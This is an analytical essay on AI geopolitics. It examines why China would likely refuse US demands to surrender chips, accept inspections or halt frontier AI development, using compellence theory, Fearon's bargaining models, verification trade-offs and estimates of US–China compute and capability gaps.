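# Why rivals refuse demands to halt AI development that would weaken their future bargaining power

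## The demand to halt AI work and why it differs from other demands

A state that leads in frontier AI may press a lagging rival to give up some or all of its AI development. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. The leader might fear the military uses of the rival's AI, or fear that hurried work anywhere will produce systems nobody can control. In 2026, the leader is the United States and the rival is China.

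Such a demand could take three forms:

- Give up chips. The rival hands over the specialised processors that train and run AI systems, or agrees not to buy or make more of them. The number and quality of its chips mainly set a country's compute, the quantity of computing work it has available for AI.
- Accept intrusive inspections. Foreign inspectors enter the rival's data centres, count the chips and check what the chips are computing.
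- Stop frontier AI work. The rival ends the development of systems more capable than those it already has, though it might keep using the existing ones.

A leader could well ask for all of these at once, since a promise to stop is hard to confirm without inspections and easy to break if the rival keeps its chips. A rival that agrees to any of them will probably have less bargaining power in the next dispute between the two states. A government that expects this may refuse even under a serious threat, and then evade the demand, race to develop AI or, in the worst case, attack.

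### Telling a state to stop what it already does

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, and scholars of military threats still use the distinction. Deterrence uses threats to keep a state from starting something, such as an invasion. Compellence uses threats to make a state do something or stop something it is already doing, such as occupying territory with its army. China already has companies building advanced models, so an order to stop them is compellence.

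In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, the political scientist Todd Sechser (2011) defines compellence strictly enough to sort historical cases, and finds 210 episodes that fit. One state must explicitly demand that another materially change the status quo, and must back the demand with a threat of military force. A demand to drop a plan not yet carried out does not count. In 1950, for example, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned Washington to keep its troops south of the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. Sechser leaves this out because the troops had not yet crossed the line. By the same rule, a demand to shut down a training run (the long computation that produces a model) already under way would be compellence if backed by a threat of force, but a demand not to begin a planned run would not.

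The rival might not classify the demand the same way. Sechser recounts an objection by the scholars Lebow and Stein, who argued that Washington saw its threats against China in the 1950s as a defense of Taiwan, while Beijing saw them as an attempt to force an unnatural division of the country. A government that regards steady progress in AI as its normal condition could likewise see a cap on future models as an order to stop, however the leader words it.

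*How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss, 2025) puts the historical success rate of compellence at 35%, but that figure pools demands of every sort, so it is only a starting point. Sechser collects several explanations for why compellence is difficult. The threatening state has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. Giving in under threat is humiliating, and people resist a loss harder than they pursue an equal gain. Barry Posen's explanation bears most directly on AI: yielding to a compellent threat invites further predation, while yielding to a deterrent threat does not.

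Posen's worry would matter less if the demander could make a reliable promise not to punish compliance or follow it with further demands. Pauly and Weiss treat such promises as part of an effective threat, because the target has to believe that its choice determines whether it is punished. Sechser notes that some observers of the 2003 American ultimatum to Iraq think the Bush administration intended to invade whatever Iraq replied. If they are right, Iraq could have gained nothing by complying.

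### A payment and a line of fortifications

Bargaining power is how good a deal a state can insist on, given what it would get if talks failed. A state that could fight off an attack or withstand a blockade can turn down a bad offer. Unlike a concession that is only expensive, a power-shifting concession reduces this ability, so the state gives up something now and also bargains from a weaker position in every later negotiation.

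Money is the plainest example of a concession that is expensive but does little to weaken a state's position in later bargaining. After the First World War, Britain and France repeatedly demanded reparations from Germany under threat of force, and Sechser counts several separate episodes because each new demand came with a new threat. The creditors did come back for more, as Posen would expect. But paying in gold took no territory or troops from Germany, so the government was about as able to resist the next demand as it had been before, although its ability was already limited because the peace treaty had cut its army. The difference between this kind of concession and one that weakens a state is a matter of degree, because a large enough payment would reduce any state's defences.

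Czechoslovakia faced a different kind of demand in September 1938, when Adolf Hitler threatened war unless it gave up the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking border regions. Britain and France agreed to the transfer at the Munich conference, which excluded Czechoslovakia, and the government in Prague gave in. The border regions contained the mountains that shielded the country and most of the concrete fortifications it had been building against a German invasion. Hitler had said publicly that this was his last territorial demand in Europe. In March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands and met almost no resistance.

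Czechoslovakia lost farms, factories and people with the Sudetenland, but the larger loss was its fortifications there. Without them Prague could not refuse the next demand, and nothing held Hitler to his word once he had them. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides might prefer to conflict fails, or should fail, because one side cannot bind itself to keep the deal after it has grown stronger. The political scientist James Fearon built formal models of the problem, which provide a way to work out how much such a concession gives up.

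The Czechoslovak government did not refuse, though. Its allies had deserted it and it expected to fight Germany alone, so refusing looked worse than conceding. A state has reason to refuse a concession that shifts power to its rival, but it may concede anyway if the alternative is bad enough. Unlike China, Czechoslovakia also had no nuclear weapons.

Demands to halt AI work look more like the demand for the Sudetenland than a demand for gold, because chips and research programmes are means of producing future strength. Some of that strength is military. Washington restricts chip exports partly to keep the most advanced chips from the Chinese armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Unlike a payment, which is over once the money has changed hands, a halt has to continue for as long as the leader insists.

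### The gap between the United States and China in late 2026

How much a rival would lose by halting depends on its position when it stops. The American lead in AI models is short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind.

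By the end of the year the gap had probably widened a little. In November Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 on Epoch's index for Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the same model had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late November, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. It also noted that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and that Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, so part of the difference comes from the new method.

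The gap between American and Chinese models was large in one militarily relevant skill, attacking computer networks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which British and American government evaluators had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators called the results preliminary. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what customers can get from them.

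*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. This figure does not refute the estimates in months, because models can get similar scores on an easy test even when one is months behind. But it suggests that analysts could be wrong to assume Beijing sees itself as hopelessly behind.

In chips, by contrast, the United States has several times as much as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The ratio is about seven to one, the same multiple that Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap between the leading companies is even wider. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate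 that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even after counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad.

China's own factories will not close that gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for the American company Nvidia. (The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, serves as a common unit.) If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling has made up some of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Renting chips in other Asian countries also helped until the US Commerce Department tightened its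 rules.

If China stopped improving its models for a year while the United States carried on, its seven-month lag would become 19 months, longer than any gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. China would then have to catch up from further back with a seventh of the compute. According to ChinaTalk, much of China's pace comes from learning from American models and methods as they appear, and without that it would be 13 to 14 months behind. China might therefore catch up faster than the compute figures imply, as long as it could still copy American work.

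### A demand, a denial and a mutual slowdown

As of December 2026, no government appears to have publicly demanded that another stop its frontier AI work, though a private demand could have gone unreported. Governments and companies have done several things that could be mistaken for such a demand.

Export controls are the most important of them. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, while licensing some, such as Nvidia's H200. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long supported the controls, and Anthropic has argued for tightening them to defend America's advantage in compute. The controls are a form of denial, in which the leader withholds something of its own and the rival does not have to agree to anything, dismantle anything or admit inspectors. Denial can weaken the rival as much as a demand would, but the rival cannot prevent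 it by refusing, so the question of whether it will give in does not arise in the same way.

In a mutual slowdown, everyone holds back, including the proposer. Amodei called for something of this kind in a 2026 essay, promised to slow his own company's work and, The Straits Times reports, wanted Washington to coordinate an international effort. He repeated his support for chip controls in the same essay, and Beijing dismissed it as fearmongering. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari went further and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Her proposal was aimed at American laboratories, and she was not speaking for the US government.

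At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Washington's requests to Beijing have been modest compared with a demand to halt AI work. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls stayed out of the talks. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the agenda before the Shenzhen meeting covered the alert system, good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. None of these measures would require China to give up chips or delay research.

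American complaints about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, come closest to a demand. The US government says Chinese companies are already doing this, and China's government calls the accusations unfounded. Even if China gave up distillation entirely, it could still build frontier models with its own chips and researchers.

The three categories can overlap. A treaty that froze every country at its present level would be mutual in form but would also lock in the leader's advantage. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, an October commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, expressed this suspicion when it warned that the language of arms control could "package unilateral constraints". Analysts should therefore judge a proposal by its effect on the two sides' relative strength rather than by its name.

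The leader could also slow down alone, which requires nothing from the rival. ChinaTalk argues that limits on American laboratories would use up some of the American lead but not all of it, partly because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American advances to follow. If that is right, a leader worried about safety has less need to demand that its rival halt. But the argument rests on limited evidence about how much China gains by following, and a government that doubted it might still turn to threats.

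### The judgement and the order of its steps

Since nobody has tried the outright demand, a forecast of the answer has to come from reasoning and from comparable cases. The judgement is whether a particular rival, faced with a particular demand and a particular threat, would find giving in worse than refusing. It goes in this order:

1. Work out what the demand would take from the rival, in chips, secrets and time, and how much of that it could recover later.
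2. Calculate whether giving in is worse than refusing, counting the later disputes as well as the present one.
3. Adjust the loss for the rival's nuclear weapons, which may protect it even if it falls far behind in AI.
4. Compare the forecast with what states did when they faced similar demands in the past.
5. Compare it with how China has answered American pressure so far.
6. If refusal looks likely, forecast what the rival will do instead.
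7. Look for changes to the demand that would make accepting it better than refusing.

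## Working out what each demand would take from the rival

All three demands would weaken the rival's position in a later dispute. Giving up chips reduces the amount of AI work a country can do. Inspections give the leader information that it could use against the rival. Under a halt, the rival loses time while the leader carries on. An analyst has to trace these effects separately, because the rival has much less reason to refuse a loss it can undo in a month than one that lasts for years.

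### Chips

AI companies use the same chips to train new models, run finished models for users, and run experiments on how to train the next model better. Training a new model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). A country that hands over chips can do less of this work overall, although its government can choose which uses to cut. The country keeps the models it has already trained, since a model is a set of files, but it has fewer chips to run them on. With half the chips, it can run about half as many AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

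In a later dispute, a government might want thousands of AI agents searching its own networks for weaknesses and its rival's networks for a way in. If it can run only hundreds, it is in a worse position, even if each agent is as good as its rival's.

Nobody outside China knows how many chips the country has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every known source and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second researcher, who worked independently from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, got nearly the same number. The total breaks down roughly as follows:

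- 1,030,000 that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad
- 900,000 made in China
- 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies
- 450,000 smuggled in

China cannot hand over the chips it rents, and Washington can try on its own to cut off access to them. A demand for surrender would therefore apply to the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country.

Replacing them would take about two years at Huawei's 2026 production rate of 880,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is probably optimistic, because Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the chips Huawei is making this year depend on memory that it stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in during 2025, and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, those chips provide more than a third of the year's computing power, and without them replacement would take a little over three years. Chinese memory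 makers are expanding and several other Chinese companies make AI chips, which would shorten the wait, but a demand that also banned new production would prevent replacement altogether.

The replacements would also be worse. Huawei's current flagship has about half the arithmetic speed of the four-year-old H100, and its less mature software widens the gap. Training suffers most because the chips must constantly exchange data. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* put the bandwidth of the links in Huawei's CloudMatrix system at less than half that of Nvidia's links. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*, but leading Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training. China could therefore rebuild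 its ability to run models sooner than its ability to train them.

Even running models would be difficult. DeepSeek's order alone equals half of the 320,000 chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company could not meet demand even within China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* in Tom's Hardware.

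A partial surrender of chips would first reduce how much AI work China could do, and only a nearly complete one would end training. If China gave up nine-tenths of the chips on its soil, it would still have about 180,000 H100-equivalents, which on a simple count is enough for a large training run. But Chinese companies would have to pool those chips, and they would have far fewer left for experiments and agents.

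### Inspections

Inspections would leave the rival's chips in place but could still weaken its security. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this risk to explain why governments so often refuse inspections. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to show that the inspected state is not cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could exploit the information in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

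They describe it with a model of two states, a builder that could secretly make forbidden arms and a watcher that looks for signs of it. Trying to make the arms costs the builder *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Three more quantities matter:

- *S* is what the two states save by having a deal, since they avoid an arms race or a war.
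- *G* is how much better off the builder would be with the new arms than after being caught.
- δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a state values next period's benefits relative to this period's.

The watcher can use the savings to reward the builder for complying. The most the builder can lose by cheating is therefore *S*, and a deal can hold only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ δ × λ × *G* − *k*

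The left side is the builder's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. As an invented example, suppose everything the two states are disputing is worth 1 per period, with δ = 0.95, λ = 0.2, *k* = 0.5, *S* = 2 and *G* = 8. The watcher then has to catch at least 42% of failed attempts in each period. If the forbidden arms are more valuable, with *G* = 10, the minimum rises to 67%.

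Monitoring can also be too close for a deal to hold. The watcher learns more about how to beat the builder as monitoring increases, and beyond some level it would do better to break the deal and attack or build up its own forces. If that level were 50%, a deal would be possible when *G* is 8 but not when it is 10. This is a commitment problem on the side of the demander, which cannot bind itself not to use what its inspectors learn.

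AI looks like a hard case for such a deal. A secret breakthrough might be very valuable, which raises the minimum, and a forbidden training run uses the same machines as permitted work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers what a monitor might need to check that a run stayed below an agreed size: the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are, the network traffic and details of the computation itself. The monitor could also use this information to work out how quickly the state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. In China's case, the monitor might also learn which military-linked universities have obtained Nvidia chips. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get them, according to The Straits Times.

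A rival that lists its sites for inspection also gives the leader a list of targets. The rival would lose little by declaring its largest data centres, because satellites can already find them by their size and power supply. It would lose more by declaring sites that the leader had not found, including any that run on smuggled chips. Epoch AI inferred from customs figures that more than $3 billion of chips may have been smuggled into China through Malaysia. Inspectors who could read serial numbers might trace the shipments and help Washington close the route.

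A lagging state also has reason to be secretive because inspectors might discover how weak it is. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would expose what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Its government feared that France would then stop trusting its promise of protection against Germany. Inspections would similarly show whether China's chip count was near the bottom or the top of ChinaTalk's range. A number near the top might make the leader take China more seriously, so inspections would not always hurt the inspected state.

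Iraq in the 1990s shows how severe the trade-off can be. The office that had concealed its weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn how he was protected. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to sites tied to his security, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Investigators after the 2003 war thought Saddam had wanted Iran and his domestic enemies to remain unsure whether he had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the investigators misread him, and cite recordings in which he and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. On either account, Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspectors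 other than hiding weapons, so if China turned inspectors away, the refusal would not be good evidence that it was cheating.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about AI in particular. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Technologies in this zone have civilian and military uses that look almost the same, and they are so widely used in the economy and the armed forces that checking for cheating would expose economic or military secrets. The idea builds on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which compared major weapon technologies of the past 150 years. They reject the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for AI. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little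 about the country's other forces, but an inspector checking an advanced AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and the state's plans for using it.

Their argument is strongest against rules on what AI may be used for, since enforcing those rules requires telling a military model from a civilian one. Counting the chips in a commercial data centre would reveal much less. Daley considers a large training cluster harder to monitor than missile silos, which satellites can count, but easier than biological facilities, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

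Governments have reduced the trade-off between verification and secrecy before. In the 1980s American negotiators dropped their demand to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and place. Instead, they devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Daley thinks AI monitoring similarly needs to show compliance without exposing other secrets, but calls it conjecture whether anyone can build a system that would work against a hostile state.

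Better technology will not necessarily solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that the information that confirms compliance can also give a military advantage. Daley adds that AI makes this worse over time. Reports that each reveal almost nothing could together show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a government could store them to analyse later with better AI. The inspected state therefore has to guess what its rival will be able to infer in five years, and is likely to assume the worst.

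### A twelve-month halt

A halt takes time from the rival but not its chips or secrets. The research organisation METR's main measure of AI progress is the longest task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time.

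Suppose the leader and the rival both have models that can complete a ten-hour task, and the rival stops for a year while the leader continues. The length of task the leader's models can complete would double three times in that year, from ten hours to 80, which is about two weeks of work for a person. The rival's models would still be limited to ten-hour tasks.

China would begin the halt about seven months behind, which is 1.75 doublings, or a factor of about 3.4. By the end it would be 19 months behind, which is nearly five doublings, or a factor of about 27.

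These factors depend heavily on the doubling time. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, calculated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, a one-year halt would forgo a 17-fold increase in time horizon. For the whole period since 2019, METR's figure was about 196 days, which gives a factor of less than four. METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the 80 hours in the example is an extrapolation beyond what anyone has measured well.

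The example makes three other assumptions:

- The leader keeps up its pace for the whole year. It might not, since Amodei has promised to slow Anthropic's development of frontier models and OpenAI has pledged similar measures.
- The rival's models do not improve at all. In practice it might get more out of them without training new ones, because some recent gains have come from giving a model more computing time to work through each problem.
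- The rival resumes at its old speed. It might be slower, because it has lost people and momentum, or faster, because it can copy what the leader has worked out in the meantime.

Even if all the assumptions held, the rival would not be eight times weaker as a country. Task length measures what one AI system can do. It doesn't measure how many copies a country can run, how widely its companies and armed forces use them, or other sources of state power, such as industry and nuclear weapons. A model that can do ten-hour tasks may be good enough for most of what a government wants. But in some kinds of work, a modest difference in ability can decide whether an operation succeeds. In a network attack, for instance, a model that stalls halfway fails to take over the network.

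The effect on staff and know-how is harder to quantify. The Iraqi programmes suggest that knowledge can outlast a halt, because Iraq kept the people it would have needed to restart. A government could do the same by paying its AI researchers to work on permitted projects. But Iraq was trying to make weapons that other states had built long before, so its experts' knowledge kept most of its value. AI methods change from month to month, and a researcher away from frontier work for a year would have a lot to catch up on. Some would probably leave for countries where the work continued, and they would be hard to get back.

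### Whether a lead widens by itself

So far we have assumed that the leader's speed doesn't depend on the size of its lead, but it might. If AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, the state with the best models and the most chips will improve its models fastest, and its lead will grow even if the rival never stops. Suppose the leader's doubling time fell to three months after the halt while the rival's stayed at four. Over the next year, the leader would complete four doublings and the rival three, so the gap would double again even with both working at full speed.

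There is some evidence that this has begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The Straits Times wrote that AI systems have begun to improve themselves with minimal human intervention, which is more than Anthropic's figures support.

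Independent testing has been less encouraging for the idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. If choosing good experiments and interpreting them still depends on people, better agents will speed up research by less than their share of the work suggests.

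The gap between the two countries has not clearly widened either, since the US government's eight-month estimate for 2026 is close to the earlier average. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in 2026, almost matched the leading American models, according to The Straits Times. American officials attributed this partly to smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation. If they are right, a leader's advances can reach its rival through these channels, which makes it harder for a lead to reinforce itself.

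Vaynman and Volpe's 2025 chapter assumes that leads will stay short and that neither side will be sure how long they will last. The record up to 2026 fits that assumption but doesn't rule out a change. Anthropic's figure rose from almost nothing to a quarter within six months, so any effect on the gap between countries might not have shown up yet.

An analyst should therefore treat a self-widening lead as a real possibility, one that would make the rival lose more by accepting any of the three demands. The forecast depends more on what the rival believes about such a lead than on whether the belief is correct. The political scientist Karl Mueller makes this point about attacks in the same RAND collection, writing that a government that believes its rival is about to gain an overwhelming advantage may act on that belief even if it is wrong. A Chinese leadership that believed the strongest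 American claims about self-improving AI would see a twelve-month halt as a possibly permanent defeat.

### When both sides stop

The rival would lose much less from a halt that also bound the leader. In the worked example, China would end the year seven months behind instead of 19, a factor of 3.4 in task length instead of 27. It would give up the chance to catch up during the halt.

How much that chance is worth depends on where the rival thinks the race is going. If Chinese officials believe their state media's figure of a 3% performance gap, they may expect to catch up soon, and a freeze would stop them just before they did. If they expect American models to pull away, a freeze would keep them from falling further behind. So the possibility that a lead could keep widening on its own makes a one-sided halt worse for the rival but a shared halt more attractive. Daley similarly observes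 that a state that expects to fall behind might welcome an agreement to give advance warning of large training runs, while a leader that expects a lasting advantage would not.

If the freeze covered only the training of new models, the leader could keep adding chips and run ever more copies of the models it already had. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, a falling share, though the estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

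A freeze that also covered chips would stop that gap from growing, but it would also stop China from narrowing it. China might lose little over the next few years, since Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Over a longer period, the freeze would end China's effort to build an independent chip industry. When it was lifted, the leader would restart with several times as much compute as its rival. Whether the two sides could agree on limits that deal with these objections depends on how mutual caps are designed.

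### Grading the demands

The table grades each demand on four features that affect whether a rival would accept it. The grades apply to China's position in late 2026. A rival with a large chip industry of its own would lose less by giving up chips.

| Demand | Size of loss | Speed | Reversibility | Can it be split into small steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up all chips in the country | Very large: training, agents and experiments all shrink | Immediate, on delivery | Poor: two to three years or more to rebuild, with worse chips | Yes, in batches |
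| Accept intrusive inspections | Small if inspectors only count chips, large if they see computations or hidden sites | Fast: much of it comes with the first visits | Mixed: the rival can expel inspectors but cannot take back what they learned | Partly: one site at a time, though uninspected sites leave room for cheating |
| Stop frontier work for a year, alone | Large: about eightfold in task length on top of the existing gap | Gradual, growing each month | Mixed: work can restart quickly, but lost time is hard to make up | Yes, by the month or by type of work |
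| Stop for a year, with the leader | Small to moderate: the rival loses a chance to catch up | Gradual | Good, if both restart together | Yes, by the month |

The rival's decision depends partly on how quickly it must concede and whether it can do so in steps. A state that concedes in small steps can stop if the leader breaks its promises, whereas one that concedes everything at once cannot. Formal models of bargaining make this difference precise. On that basis, a one-sided halt is less dangerous to accept than its size suggests, because the rival could agree to two months, see what the leader did, and resume work if the leader returned with new demands.

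That protection disappears if the leader demands everything at once. A rival that halts but keeps its chips can threaten to start again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. If the rival has also handed over its chips, it cannot restart for at least two years. And if inspectors have been through its data centres, the leader knows where to look and where to strike if the rival tries to rebuild in secret.

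## Calculating whether giving in is worse than refusing

A rival that stands to lose this much may still give in if refusing would be even worse, as the Czechoslovak government decided in 1938. An analyst comparing the two options has to put a value on every later dispute as well as the present one. James Fearon's models do this for states that threaten each other with war. A demand to halt AI work might be backed by a lesser threat, such as sanctions, and the calculation would need some changes to fit that case.

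### Why two states should usually be able to settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war when both sides lose something by fighting, which means there should always be a settlement that both would have preferred. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. The set of such splits is the bargaining range.

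Some settlements are better for both states than war whenever fighting is costly and the states don't enjoy gambling, so greed on one side and weakness on the other can't explain a war by themselves. Fearon finds two explanations that can account for war between rational governments.

Private information can lead rivals to judge their chances differently. Before the war of 1904, Russia thought it could almost certainly beat Japan and refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at 50–50, because Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Japan could not explain how it planned to win without helping Russia stop it. A government with a secret AI project would have the same difficulty proving its strength.

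The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when the two sides agree about their relative strength. A state that knows its rival is growing stronger might attack now. Fearon argues that it would do so mainly because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than because it fears a future invasion. A Chinese government could reason this way about American AI without expecting an American invasion.

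A concession can create the same problem. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union went to war. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

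### A model in which concessions change the odds of winning

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, works this out as a game between two states. They share a stock of territory or other resources, and holding all of it is worth 1 per period. The stock is also a source of military strength. He calls the players state 1 and state 2. State 1 makes the demands, so it corresponds to the leader, and state 2 corresponds to the rival. Each period has three steps:

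1. The leader announces a new division of the stock.
2. The rival either accepts the division or goes to war.
3. If the rival accepts, each state enjoys its share for that period, and the new division sets the odds of winning a war in the next period. If the rival fights, the winner takes everything for good and the game ends.

The rival's choice depends on four quantities:

- *x* is the share that the leader holds now, and *y* is the share that it demands.
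- *p*(*x*) is the probability that the leader would win a war when it holds *x*. This probability never falls as *x* rises.
- *c* is what a war would cost the rival.
- δ is the discount factor. A benefit of 1 in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

A rival that fights immediately faces the old odds, because the leader has not yet had time to turn its gains into strength. If the rival waits one period, it faces the new odds, so a period is as long as the leader needs to exploit a concession. For a halt to AI development, that might be a few months, since the gap between the two sides' models grows every month.

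If neither side minds risk, the rival accepts a demand when

(1 − *p*(*x*))/(1 − δ) − *c* ≤ (1 − *y*) + δ × [(1 − *p*(*y*))/(1 − δ) − *c*]

The left side is the value of fighting now. The rival wins with probability 1 − *p*(*x*), gets the whole stock forever if it wins, and incurs *c* either way. The right side is the value of conceding. The rival keeps 1 − *y* for one period and then starts the next period with worse odds of winning.

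The bracket on the right contains the value of fighting in the next period, even though the rival may never fight, because the leader always demands as much as it can get without a war. Whatever the rival concedes today, the leader's next demand will leave it with only what it could have got by fighting at the new odds. The rival's later loss from a concession therefore depends on how much the concession changes those odds.

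### Small slices and no war

The simplest case is *p*(*x*) = *x*, where a state that holds half the resources has half a chance of winning. Putting this into the rule and solving for the largest demand that the rival will accept gives

*y* = *x* + *c* × (1 − δ)²

Suppose each side holds half, δ is 0.9 and war would cost the rival 1. The largest slice the rival will give up is 1 × 0.1², or 0.01. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the leader demands 0.51, the rival keeps 0.49 this period and its position next period is worth 0.9 × (4.9 − 1) = 3.51, for a total of 4, the same as fighting. If the leader demands 0.52, conceding is worth 3.9, so the rival fights.

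If the object in dispute doesn't affect power, like a payment in gold, the odds stay at 50–50 whatever the rival gives up. The largest single demand it will accept is then *c* × (1 − δ), or 0.1, which is ten times as much as when the concession weakens it. The rival only has to make this concession once, because fighting is still worth as much to it afterwards and the leader can extract nothing more.

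When the concession does affect power, the leader takes another 0.01 every period. After ten periods it has taken as much as in the gold case, and it keeps going. After 40 periods the rival holds a tenth of the stock. The rival would then lose as much in a war as it could hope to win, so the leader can take the rest without a fight.

In each period, the rival foresees the whole sequence and still correctly judges that the next concession is too small to be worth a war. Fearon proves that war never happens in this game if the resources can be divided as finely as necessary, power changes smoothly with them, and the states don't like gambling. He compares the result to "salami tactics", or taking something one thin slice at a time.

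The slices get thinner when war would be less damaging, because the rival is more willing to fight. They also get thinner when the discount factor is higher, because a rival that cares more about the future is more reluctant to weaken itself now. Raising the discount factor to 0.95 shrinks the slice from 0.01 to 0.0025.

Whether the leader's demands ever stop depends on how steeply power rises with resources. Suppose an extra 0.1 of the stock adds only 0.05 to the leader's chance of winning. With the other numbers unchanged, the rival gives up more in the first period, about 0.018, because the loss weakens it less. But the demands then shrink, and they stop when the leader holds 0.7. At that point, the rival's remaining 0.3 is worth as much to it as fighting, because it has lost resources faster than it has lost the ability to defend them.

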